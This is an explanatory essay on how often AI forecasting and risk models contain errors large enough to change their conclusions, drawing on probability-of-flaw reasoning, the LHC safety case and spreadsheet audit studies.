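# How often AI forecasts and risk models contain decisive errors

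## The models behind AI strategy and the ways they can be wrong

AI forecasting and risk models are calculations that help people decide what to do about AI before the outcome is known. Some estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, some how fast it will improve after that, and some whether a precaution is worth taking. They range from a few lines of arithmetic to simulations with dozens of adjustable numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, describes two of these models, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors and Tom Davidson's takeoff framework, as shaping expectations across research, industry and government.

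Someone who acts on an AI forecast or risk model needs to know how often such models contain mistakes large enough to reverse their conclusions. Counting these mistakes requires some agreement on what the models are, what a mistake is, and when a mistake matters.

### Three kinds of model

The simplest is the compute extrapolation. Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of measurements that this research group updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for the leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020. To turn that into a date, a forecaster needs only a guess at how much compute some capability requires. With an invented requirement:

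> The compute needed is 10,000 times that of the largest training run in January 2027, and the compute of the largest run grows fivefold each year. It will reach the required level in log(10,000) ÷ log(5) = 4 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 5.7 years, which is late 2032.

This is a small timelines model, which estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Most such models also account for better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation. They use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a reference year. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, one FLOP today counts as ten. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better chips, more spending and better algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 10 times a year. At that rate, meeting a requirement of 10,000 times more effective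 compute takes four years, and the date moves up to early 2031. Modelers need to state the reference point, because the measured gain can depend heavily on it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the same progress can look unbounded against one older algorithm and nonexistent against another.

Forecasters also extrapolate what AI systems can do. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. AI systems are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean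 that the system works alone for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one system with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time for the horizon of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. On that trend, going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, would take just under two years.

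A takeoff model covers how fast AI capability grows once AI helps to develop AI. The mechanism, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lays it out, has two parts: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, offers a compact version. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them:

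The distance to cover is 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. Human effort alone covers 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so it would take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. In a full simulation that includes AI speeding up the research, it takes 5 years.

The gap between 8 and 5 years understates the feedback, because the full simulation includes bottlenecks that the short calculation leaves out. With those bottlenecks and no help from AI, the simulation gave 12 years, and AI's help cut that to 5. How much help to expect is contested. One simple rule, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), sets the speedup at 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. This assumes that the remaining human tasks hold up everything else. Under this rule, automating half the tasks doubles the speed of research, automating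 90% makes it ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster.

Cost-benefit and risk calculations set the probability of a harm, times its size, against the cost of preventing it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a common form with three factors: how often someone attempts an attack, how likely the attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage follows. Since some attacks would happen anyway, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a baseline risk without language models and then works out how much AI adds. With invented numbers:

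Without AI, the expected annual loss is 10 attempts × 0.10% success × $20 billion = $200 million. With AI, it is 10 × 0.15% × $20 billion = $300 million. AI adds $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removes this increase for $60 million a year is worth buying.

### When an error is decisive

A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would change the conclusion or decision people use the model to support. Judging whether an error is decisive therefore requires knowing how people use the model.

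Suppose that someone corrects an input in the compute sketch and the crossing moves from late 2032 to late 2030. A legislature that had timed a reporting law to take effect in January 2032, comfortably ahead of the capability, would now be more than a year late. A student weighing a four-year doctorate that starts in early 2027 had expected nearly two years of work in the field before the crossing, and now has none. A foundation planning a 25-year research programme would start it this year on either date. The same two-year error is decisive for the law, quite possibly for the student, and not for the foundation. (Laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute are exposed in a further way, since faster growth brings more AI models under them. Epoch AI therefore projected the number of models above several thresholds up to 2030 with a conservative and an aggressive scenario on either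 side of its median.)

Decisions also depend on values and constraints. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently, so correcting a forecast may change only one of their decisions. A model with a large error can also still be useful if the question doesn't require much precision. Jackson and colleagues describe two risk models that disagree widely about annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order. The disagreement doesn't affect which safeguard is chosen as best, but it could change the answer to whether the damage exceeds a legal limit.

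Officials who appraise public spending can check whether an error would be decisive by working out an input's switching value, the value at which an option stops being worth the money. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), part of the British government's guidance, does this for an invented project, Willow, which needs an initial investment of £2 million and yields a net benefit of about £582,000. If equipment costs were 40% higher every year, the net benefit would still be £432,000, so an error of that size would not change the decision. The project would stop being worth the money if the initial investment reached about £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%. In the AI safeguard sketch, the switching value for the damage per attack is $12 billion. If the true figure is $14 billion instead of the estimated $20 billion, the estimate is badly off but the safeguard is still worth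 the money.

The effect of an error depends on the true value as well as the error's size. Under the 1/(1 − f) rule, overstating the automated share by five percentage points raises the estimated speedup only from 1.43 to 1.54 when the true share is 30%, but doubles it from 10 to 20 when the true share is 90%.

The general method for finding such places is sensitivity analysis, which involves changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see which of them affect the result. METR's note gives the example of the AI Futures Model, a 33-parameter timelines model in which a single parameter, for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could shift the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Analysts can use sensitivity analysis to find where a wrong input would most affect the result and, as Jackson and colleagues note, where inaccuracy matters less, but they cannot use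 it to establish that an input is wrong.

### Theory, model and calculation errors

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sorts the ways a risk estimate can fail into three types, which also apply to forecasts. The forecast of a late-2032 crossing can fail in any of the three ways.

A theory error is a wrong background assumption. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the rate at which it loses heat, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay warms the planet. In an invented AI example, a forecaster assumes that more training compute reliably brings more capability, when the capability in question depends on slow physical experiments that training cannot replace. The forecaster's estimate that the capability requires 10,000 times more compute is then meaningless, even though the arithmetic is right.

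A model error is a wrong representation of the particular case, including wrong input values. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7. For the AI example, suppose the largest training run uses a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and that the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year (Epoch AI's figure for the growth in computing power of the chips sold each quarter). If the largest run grows by a factor of 5 a year, its share doubles annually and it uses the whole supply after 3.3 years. From then on it can grow only by a factor of 2.5 a year, which moves the crossing from late 2032 to mid-2034. The forecaster's theory was fine, but the model left out the limit on computing power. Davidson's calculation allows for this limit by assuming that growth falls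 from about 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

Calculation errors are mistakes in arithmetic or code. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced values in imperial units and another read them as metric. In the compute sketch, an analyst might use the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, when the formula needs the base-10 logarithm, which is 0.70. The calculation becomes 4 ÷ 1.61, which moves the crossing earlier, to mid-2029. The result doesn't look odd, because many people expect dates like that.

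The boundaries between these types of error are slightly blurred. Ord and colleagues note that leaving out radioactive heat today would be a model error, because the theory is now common knowledge. They also judge theories and models by adequacy rather than truth. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false in detail but good enough for most purposes. Whether a theory or model is adequate depends on the precision the user needs, and the same error can likewise be decisive for one decision but not for another.

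### What is not an error

A forecast can give a wide range without being in error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly gain from better algorithms at 2 to 6 times. Combined with 5-fold yearly growth in physical compute, effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year, and the 10,000-fold requirement takes 2.7 to 4 years to meet. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure, gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction for time horizons, and wider ones for the best recent systems. A forecaster who carries such ranges through to the answer is being honest about uncertainty. Dropping them and reporting a single month is a model error, as is giving a range that is far too narrow. Even a well-made range covers only the uncertainties the modeller included, so the chance that the whole argument is flawed needs separate treatment.

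Disputed judgements are harder to sort. Whether to discount future benefits at the British government's 3.5% a year is partly a question of values, and a critic who prefers 1% has not caught the Treasury in a slip. Similarly, METR's note describes its own parameter values as basically educated guesses; another modeller could guess differently without either of them being refuted. But judgement can shade into error when a modeller reads too much out of a convenient choice. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example from takeoff models. Many of them use the equation

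dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is AI capability, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is at all above 1, capability shoots up to infinity at a finite date. With A = 1 at the start and k = 1 a year, that date is ten years off for r = 1.1, five for r = 1.2, and never for r = 1. In this family of equations, everything faster than exponential ends in a vertical line. Ord shows that this is a property of the family: with dA/dt = A log(A), growth also outruns every exponential and yet stays finite at every date. Choosing the power law is a defensible judgement. Concluding from faster-than-exponential progress alone that a vertical line must follow is a mistake.

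A sound forecast can also turn out wrong. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a capability arrives by 2035 and it does not, the one-in-ten case may have occurred. Kelvin's estimate, by contrast, was a theory error, because a false assumption led him to a range that excluded the true age, though nobody could fairly blame him for it. Two mistakes can also cancel, so that a flawed forecast gets the date right.

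One outcome is therefore weak evidence about a model, but a backtest supplies more cases. The modeller runs the model from a past date, using only what people knew then, and checks whether it reproduces what happened next. Insurers can backtest flood models against flood records, but the records for AI are sparse. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and that damage estimates for smaller incidents vary widely between sources. According to METR's note, a backtest of its own timelines model is probably infeasible, because the model mainly concerns the effect of AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025.

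### Why an error rate needs a denominator

A list of known errors in AI models doesn't give an error rate unless we also know how many models critics checked and how they chose them. Decisive errors in six models would be a very bad record if critics had examined eight, but a fairly good one if they had examined two hundred. Critics pick models that are famous, that reach conclusions they distrust, or that have published code, rather than a random sample, so errors in six of eight suspicious models are weak evidence about the models nobody suspected. Undetected errors also lower the measured rate, because the models containing them are counted as sound. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per formula, per model or per decision, and the same mistakes can produce a tiny rate by one measure and an alarming one by another.

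No systematic count of decisive errors in AI strategy models is known. Such a count would draw a sample from a list of models, have competent outsiders check each one, and record which errors changed a stated conclusion. Sarma and colleagues call their own review unsystematic, explain that much of the literature is on blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than in indexed journals, and say that a more systematic treatment would be valuable. They add that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has been systematically and independently replicated. Ord and colleagues found in 2008 that there were no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, or in scientific papers generally. Any figure for AI strategy models therefore has to be estimated from neighbouring fields where people did count errors, and from the few AI models that outsiders have examined in detail.

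## How the chance of a hidden error should change a model's answer

Even without a measured error rate, a reader can allow for the chance that a forecast is wrong. In a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Ord and colleagues showed how to do this with a little probability theory.

### The discounting formula

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a catastrophe, X, at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the analyst's argument, A, is sound, so it is P(X|A), the probability of X given A. Someone deciding what to do about the catastrophe needs P(X), which also takes in the chance of a bad argument. The rules of probability connect the two:

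P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An analyst can guard against one part of an argument failing, for instance by proving the same point in two ways, but cannot guard against the whole argument failing, because that would take a further argument, which could also fail.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if it were flawed, again one in a thousand. Then

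P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the analyst's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. An analyst who declares the catastrophe impossible does no better, since setting P(X|A) to zero still leaves one in a million.

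AI risk estimates are usually much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny. So take an invented risk model that puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 10%. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is unsound, and would say 5% if it were. Then

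P(X) = 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 8.5%

This reader distrusts the model 300 times as much as Ord and colleagues distrusted their solid-looking argument, yet the answer falls by only about a sixth. Rearranging the formula shows why:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The correction is the chance of unsoundness times the gap between the two probabilities. For the AI model it is 1.5 percentage points, which is small next to 10%. For the other argument it is one in a million, which is a thousand times one in a billion. Ord and colleagues add that the stakes must also be high. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

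The correction to a mid-range estimate is small only if the reader's fallback is near the model's answer. If the model says 10% and has a 30% chance of being wrong, a reader who would say 50% without it ends up at 22%. The possible answers run from 7%, if the catastrophe cannot happen when the model is wrong, to 37%, if it is then certain. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* makes the related point that when an estimate is already high, the real risk can't be a hundred times higher but could be orders of magnitude lower. Even so, a 30% chance of error cannot justify an estimate below 7%.

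Timelines models can also produce probabilities close to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 99.9% chance that some capability arrives by a certain date. A reader who has the same 30% doubt about the model, and would estimate 50% if it were wrong, should put the chance at about 85%. This raises the chance of a later arrival from 0.1% to about 15%, which could matter a great deal to anyone whose plans fail if the capability is late.

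### Evidence on how often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split it along the lines of theory, model and calculation errors. Let T mean that the background theories are adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The chance that a model is adequate depends on the theory behind it, because a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be adequate. P(C), the chance that the calculations are correct, doesn't depend on the theory or the model, because people can calculate correctly from false assumptions.

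For arguments as a whole, they use the rate at which journals retract papers as evidence. They cite a study of a large biomedical database that found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors, but later research found a much lower share. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, checked 2,047 retracted articles against investigators' reports and other records as well as the journals' own notices. They attributed only 21.3% to error and 43.4% to fraud or suspected fraud. Applying the 21.3% share would reduce the range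 for honest error alone to roughly 0.02% to 0.2%. This would still be a lower bound, and it would leave out fraud, which can also make a result false.

Some evidence on calculation errors comes from hospitals, where staff do simple arithmetic and have strong reasons to get it right. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and 15% to 40% of those errors concerned the dose, so staff got the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of administrations. Ord and colleagues estimate that risk analysts make one mistake per thousand simple calculations, based on a guess that they are more careful than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude.

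They also use a count of statistical errors from García-Berthou and Alcaraz's *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, which recalculated published results and found that 11.6% of those in *Nature* and 11.1% of those in the *British Medical Journal* were inconsistent, mostly because of rounding or copying mistakes. But only 1 of the 27 errors that could be assessed would have moved a result across the usual threshold for statistical significance. So most of the errors behind the 11% figure would not overturn a paper's argument.

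The same paper also made a more serious kind of mistake. Its other main finding was that the last digits of published statistics were suspiciously uneven. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that this finding came from applying a test for continuous quantities to the ten possible digits. A suitable test found nothing unusual, so the error was decisive, and it went uncorrected for two years in a widely reported paper about errors. The 11% figure was unaffected.

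Ord and colleagues give historical cases of errors in theories and models, but no error rates. Besides Kelvin's estimate and the Castle Bravo test, they mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. A list of famous failures isn't enough to estimate P(T). The evidence is thinnest for these errors, and checking also seems to work worst on them. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a review of research on human error, gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for mistakes in the overall design of a model.

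### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main argument for the accelerators' safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist.

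An influential version of this argument, for an older accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The paper took around 30 steps to get there. If each step had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimate. (This 0.3% is P(not A), not the chance of disaster.)

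The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers exist only on planets that have survived. When they corrected for this, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, so the accelerator still looked safe and the flaw wasn't decisive. The episode supports a substantial P(not A) but not a large P(X|not A).

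For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a safety case in layers. They argued that black holes should evaporate, that any black holes that failed to evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, which would let the cosmic-ray argument rule out danger, and that even stable, neutral ones would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Ord and colleagues praise this design but still think it falls short. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, P(X) must stay below

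1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 in 10 million

If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to law and concludes that the upper limit on the LHC's risk must be mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. That is correct for an upper limit, which is calculated by assuming disaster whenever the safety argument fails. An estimate could be far lower, depending on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, for which nobody had good evidence. The Earth's survival since then doesn't settle how large the risk was, because the Earth would very probably have survived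 a one-in-a-thousand risk too.

### How small error rates add up

The calculation for the 30-step argument works for any model built as a chain of steps. If each step has a probability p of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − p of being right. If errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. People tend to guess too low. Panko reports that when people are told that 5% of formulas are wrong, many put the chance of an error anywhere in a spreadsheet at 15% or 20%, but with only ten formulas it is already about 40%.

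Most errors do not change the conclusion, however. Let d be the share of errors that are decisive. Each step then has a probability pd of containing a decisive error, and the chance of at least one in the model is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

With d = 15%, pd is 0.15%, and the chance for 100 steps is 1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14%. So of the models with at least one error, about 22% have a decisive one. The result depends heavily on both the length of the chain and d:

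| Steps (p = 1%) | Any error | Decisive error, d = 5% | Decisive error, d = 15% | Decisive error, d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9% | 14% | 33% |
| 500 | 99% | 22% | 53% | 87% |

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives an error rate of 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial tasks such as writing a line of code, so a p of 1% is at the low end. The value of d is much less certain. García-Berthou and Alcaraz's 1 in 27 would make it about 4%. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that 9.7% of p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent, meaning that the mistake could change whether the result counts as significant. Those figures would make d about 14%. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on the use of spreadsheets in financial reporting, found no hard data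 on how many spreadsheet errors are large enough to matter.

The 14% also rests on three assumptions. One is that errors are independent, which probably makes the figure too high, because errors cluster. According to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), in one audit of 50 working spreadsheets each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If 1% of cells are wrong but each mistake spoils ten of them, a 100-cell model has only about a 10% chance of containing any mistake. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) deals with part of this problem by counting a copied formula once. One of Pryor's spreadsheets had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas. If each unique formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is still 94%.

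Assuming that every step is equally likely to be wrong and to matter can bias the result in either direction. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) argues that the error rate should vary with the complexity of each cell. Suppose only 15 of the 100 steps can affect the conclusion, and an error in any of them is decisive. If those 15 have a 1% error rate, the chance of a decisive error is again 14%. If they are the hardest steps and have a 3% rate, the chance is 37%. If the modeller took special care over them and cut the rate to 0.3%, the chance is 4%.

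The formula also leaves out checking, so its result is too high for a model that somebody has inspected. In nine experiments that Panko summarises, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Removing 60% of errors would cut the 14% to about 6%, but only if inspectors catch decisive errors as readily as trivial ones, and Panko's figures for design mistakes suggest they may not. The formula doesn't count omitted factors, such as a limit on the supply of chips, because they aren't among the n steps, and this makes its result too low.

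The safest reading of the 14% is therefore as an estimate for calculations alone. If a reader also gives the theory and the model each a 90% chance of being adequate, then P(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 0.70, which leaves the 30% chance of unsoundness used in the AI example. If the calculations were certain to be correct, P(A) would still be only 0.81.

Combining the two formulas carelessly can exaggerate the correction. Ord and colleagues define C as correct calculations, so on a strict reading even a harmless slip makes an argument unsound, and the 100-step model is unsound at least 63% of the time. But since most of those slips don't change the answer, P(X|not A) must be close to the model's answer of 10%. Someone who pairs the 63% with a fallback of 5% gets 6.8%, while using the 14% chance of a decisive error with the same fallback gives 9.3%.

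### Objections and replies

Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a flaw is a reason to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because practically any other value is higher, and to lower an estimate close to certainty for the same reason in reverse. For ordinary estimates, they accept the objection that errors can point either way or cancel out, so the chance of a flaw is no reason to raise the estimate.

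Scott Alexander gives a more general answer in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. A reader who learns that the model has a bug should move back towards 50%, because the reason for moving away from it is gone, even though the bug could be hiding an even greater certainty. P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, is therefore roughly what one would believe without the model. This also explains why the chance that a particular person wins a fair-looking lottery with a billion players should stay at one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for that person than for anyone else. On this account, the formula alone doesn't show whether AI risk estimates are too high or too low, because the direction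 of the correction depends on what else the reader knows.

P(X|not A) is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for it, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how we see some calculations. Their LHC calculation suggests a more practical reply, which is to find the guess's switching value, the point at which the decision changes. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the AI catastrophe is more than 8% likely. The model's estimate of 10%, trusted at 70%, contributes 7 percentage points. The fallback has a weight of 30%, so it must be above 3.3% to contribute more than the remaining point and make the precaution worthwhile. People whose guesses range from 4% to 40% can therefore agree to take the precaution.

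The paper applies the same reasoning to its own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, dropping a pencil seems no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the two risks balance. This is their reply to critics who worry that their argument would make even dropping a pencil look too dangerous, since no one can fully rule out that it will end the world. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also reduces doubt. If two such arguments each have a 30% chance of failing, both will fail only 9% of the time. AI forecasters should be careful about multiplying the chances this way, because two timelines models that use the same compute trend can fail together.

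The strongest practical objection is that people can use doubt selectively. Someone who dislikes a 10% estimate can stress how often models are wrong, then accept a 1% estimate without question. Ord and colleagues don't address this directly, but they warn that wanting a particular answer biases modelling, both for protesters hoping to show danger and for advocates hoping to show safety. Applying the formula to both estimates weakens each side's case. With 30% doubt and a fallback of 5%, the 10% estimate falls to 8.5% and the 1% estimate rises to 2.2%. A reader can make selective doubt harder by choosing P(not A) before seeing a model's answer, based on how often comparable models have been wrong.

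## Audits and experiments on spreadsheets

Among models comparable to AI forecasts and risk models, spreadsheets have the best-documented error rates. Like a compute extrapolation or a cost-benefit calculation, a spreadsheet model is a chain of formulas leading from inputs to results. Auditors and researchers have searched hundreds of spreadsheets for mistakes since the 1980s. Their work is often cited for the claim that about 90% of spreadsheets contain errors, which is fairly well supported for the files that auditors inspected closely. The share with an error large enough to matter is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 5% to 91%.

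### Where the 90% figure comes from

Panko pools six sets of audits covering 85 real spreadsheets. Inspectors spent several days on each file and found errors in 94% of the files. The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG examined 45 of them. Lawrence and Lee reported on another 30, which a consultancy had audited for project finance, where lenders are repaid from a single project's income. The rest came from Butler at the British tax authority and from two small studies by Lukasik and Hicks.

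| Audit | Files | With errors | What the auditors did or counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | Raised queries on a first review |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Counted results that were off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | Counted "major" errors |
| Butler | 7 | 86% | Counted errors that meant more tax was due |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | Rebuilt the model in a financial modelling language |
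| Hicks | 1 | 100% | Inspected the formulas in a team of three |

These files are not a random sample. Pryor points out that this could bias the error rate upward, if auditors see files that somebody already suspects, or downward, if they see the most useful files, which their owners have already checked more carefully than usual.

Lawrence and Lee's 100% figure needs particular caution because it means only that auditors raised at least one issue about the first version of every model. The models had an average of 2,182 unique formulas, and the auditors raised issues about 6.9% of them, with a range from 3.1% to 22.5%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, object that an issue is something an auditor asks the developer about, which may not be an error. Developers went on to revise these first versions six times on average.

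Leaving out Lawrence and Lee's 30 models barely changes the share of files with errors, since 50 of the other 55 (91%) had errors. But it lowers the average cell error rate, which is the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that are wrong, from 5.2% to about 1.3%. Panko's often-quoted 5.2% comes from 43 files, and only 13 remain without those models.

KPMG's result is the closest of the six to a count of decisive errors. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley*, the firm reported a spreadsheet as incorrect only if it had errors that would make a difference to decision makers, and 20 of the 22 files (91%) did. But Powell and colleagues complain that most of these sources give little or no information about how they defined an error. In 2003, spreadsheet audit consultants told Panko that only about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. Much of the gap between 91% and 5% is probably due to differences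 in what each group called serious and which files it saw.

The press release *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) put the 94% figure back in the news. The study was a literature review by Pak-Lok Poon and colleagues that covered more than 35 years of journal articles and included no new audit. Panko's table does not support the word "critical", because some of his sources counted errors of any size.

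### Why earlier audits found fewer errors

Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reported a much lower overall figure, with errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Of these, auditors found errors in 91% of the 54 audited from 1997 onwards, but in only about one in eight of those audited earlier.

Most of the difference comes from 273 small-business tax files covered in a 1992 report by Butler. Butler counted only errors that required extra tax, and 11% of the files had them. These files make up three-quarters of the pool, and without them the overall figure is about 63%.

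The other early auditors also used a stricter definition or put in less effort. Davies and Ikin reported major errors in four of 19 files (21%), but only five files had no errors at all. Cragg and King found errors in five of 20 files, with a single auditor spending about two hours on each.

Butler's two results are harder to reconcile. In 2000 he reported errors in six of seven files, again counting only errors that cost tax. Screening may explain the increase. The tax authority had thousands of spreadsheets to check, so its auditors stopped early if a file seemed unlikely to contain a significant error, and inspected only a small subset in detail. If the seven files came from that subset, they would have been much worse than average.

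### Fifty spreadsheets

Few of these auditors published their methods, but *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an eleven-step procedure. The researchers, at Dartmouth College's business school, trained students and recent graduates to follow it and had them audit 50 completed spreadsheets from a wide variety of sources. The trainees ran two software tools that map a sheet's structure and flag suspicious cells, then read any formulas they had not yet checked. An audit took 3.25 hours on average.

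Of the 50 spreadsheet files examined, 47 contained errors. The 483 separate errors affected 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, or 1.79%. The typical file with errors had seven, but one had 65.

Over 40% of the wrong cells were hard-coded, meaning that someone had typed a number into a formula instead of referring to the cell that holds it. If an analyst types a 3.5% discount rate into a formula, the result is correct until someone changes the rate elsewhere in the file, because the formula still uses 3.5%. Many people would call this bad practice rather than an error, and excluding it lowers the error rate to about 1.0%. The paper gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8%, depending on the definition of an error. The true rate could be higher, because the auditors had no access to the developers and accepted suspicious formulas unless they were sure the formulas were wrong.

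About 90% of the flags from the software's automatic tests were false alarms, and the tests missed 64% of the wrong cells. The auditors had also expected to find errors by changing a spreadsheet's inputs and watching its outputs, but this was fairly ineffective, partly because they often couldn't tell which numbers were inputs and which were outputs. AI forecasting models usually have an obvious output, so the method may work better on them, but a sensitivity analysis could still miss a wrong formula.

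### Twenty-five spreadsheets and their developers

None of this shows how much the errors mattered. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, tried to measure that. They recruited five organisations: two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Each organisation had five volunteers, who each supplied a spreadsheet they had built. Two researchers audited every file independently, pooled their findings, and decided with the developer whether each issue was an error. The researchers then corrected each error separately and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

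Of the 381 issues raised, only 117 (31%) proved to be errors. Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% might therefore overstate the true error rate, which would be about 2% if the same share of their issues were real errors.

Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any number. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell contained the same value as the right one. Another four changed a cell that had started at zero, so the researchers couldn't express the change as a percentage. Of the remaining 66 errors, 47 caused a change of less than 10%, and four caused a change of more than 100%.

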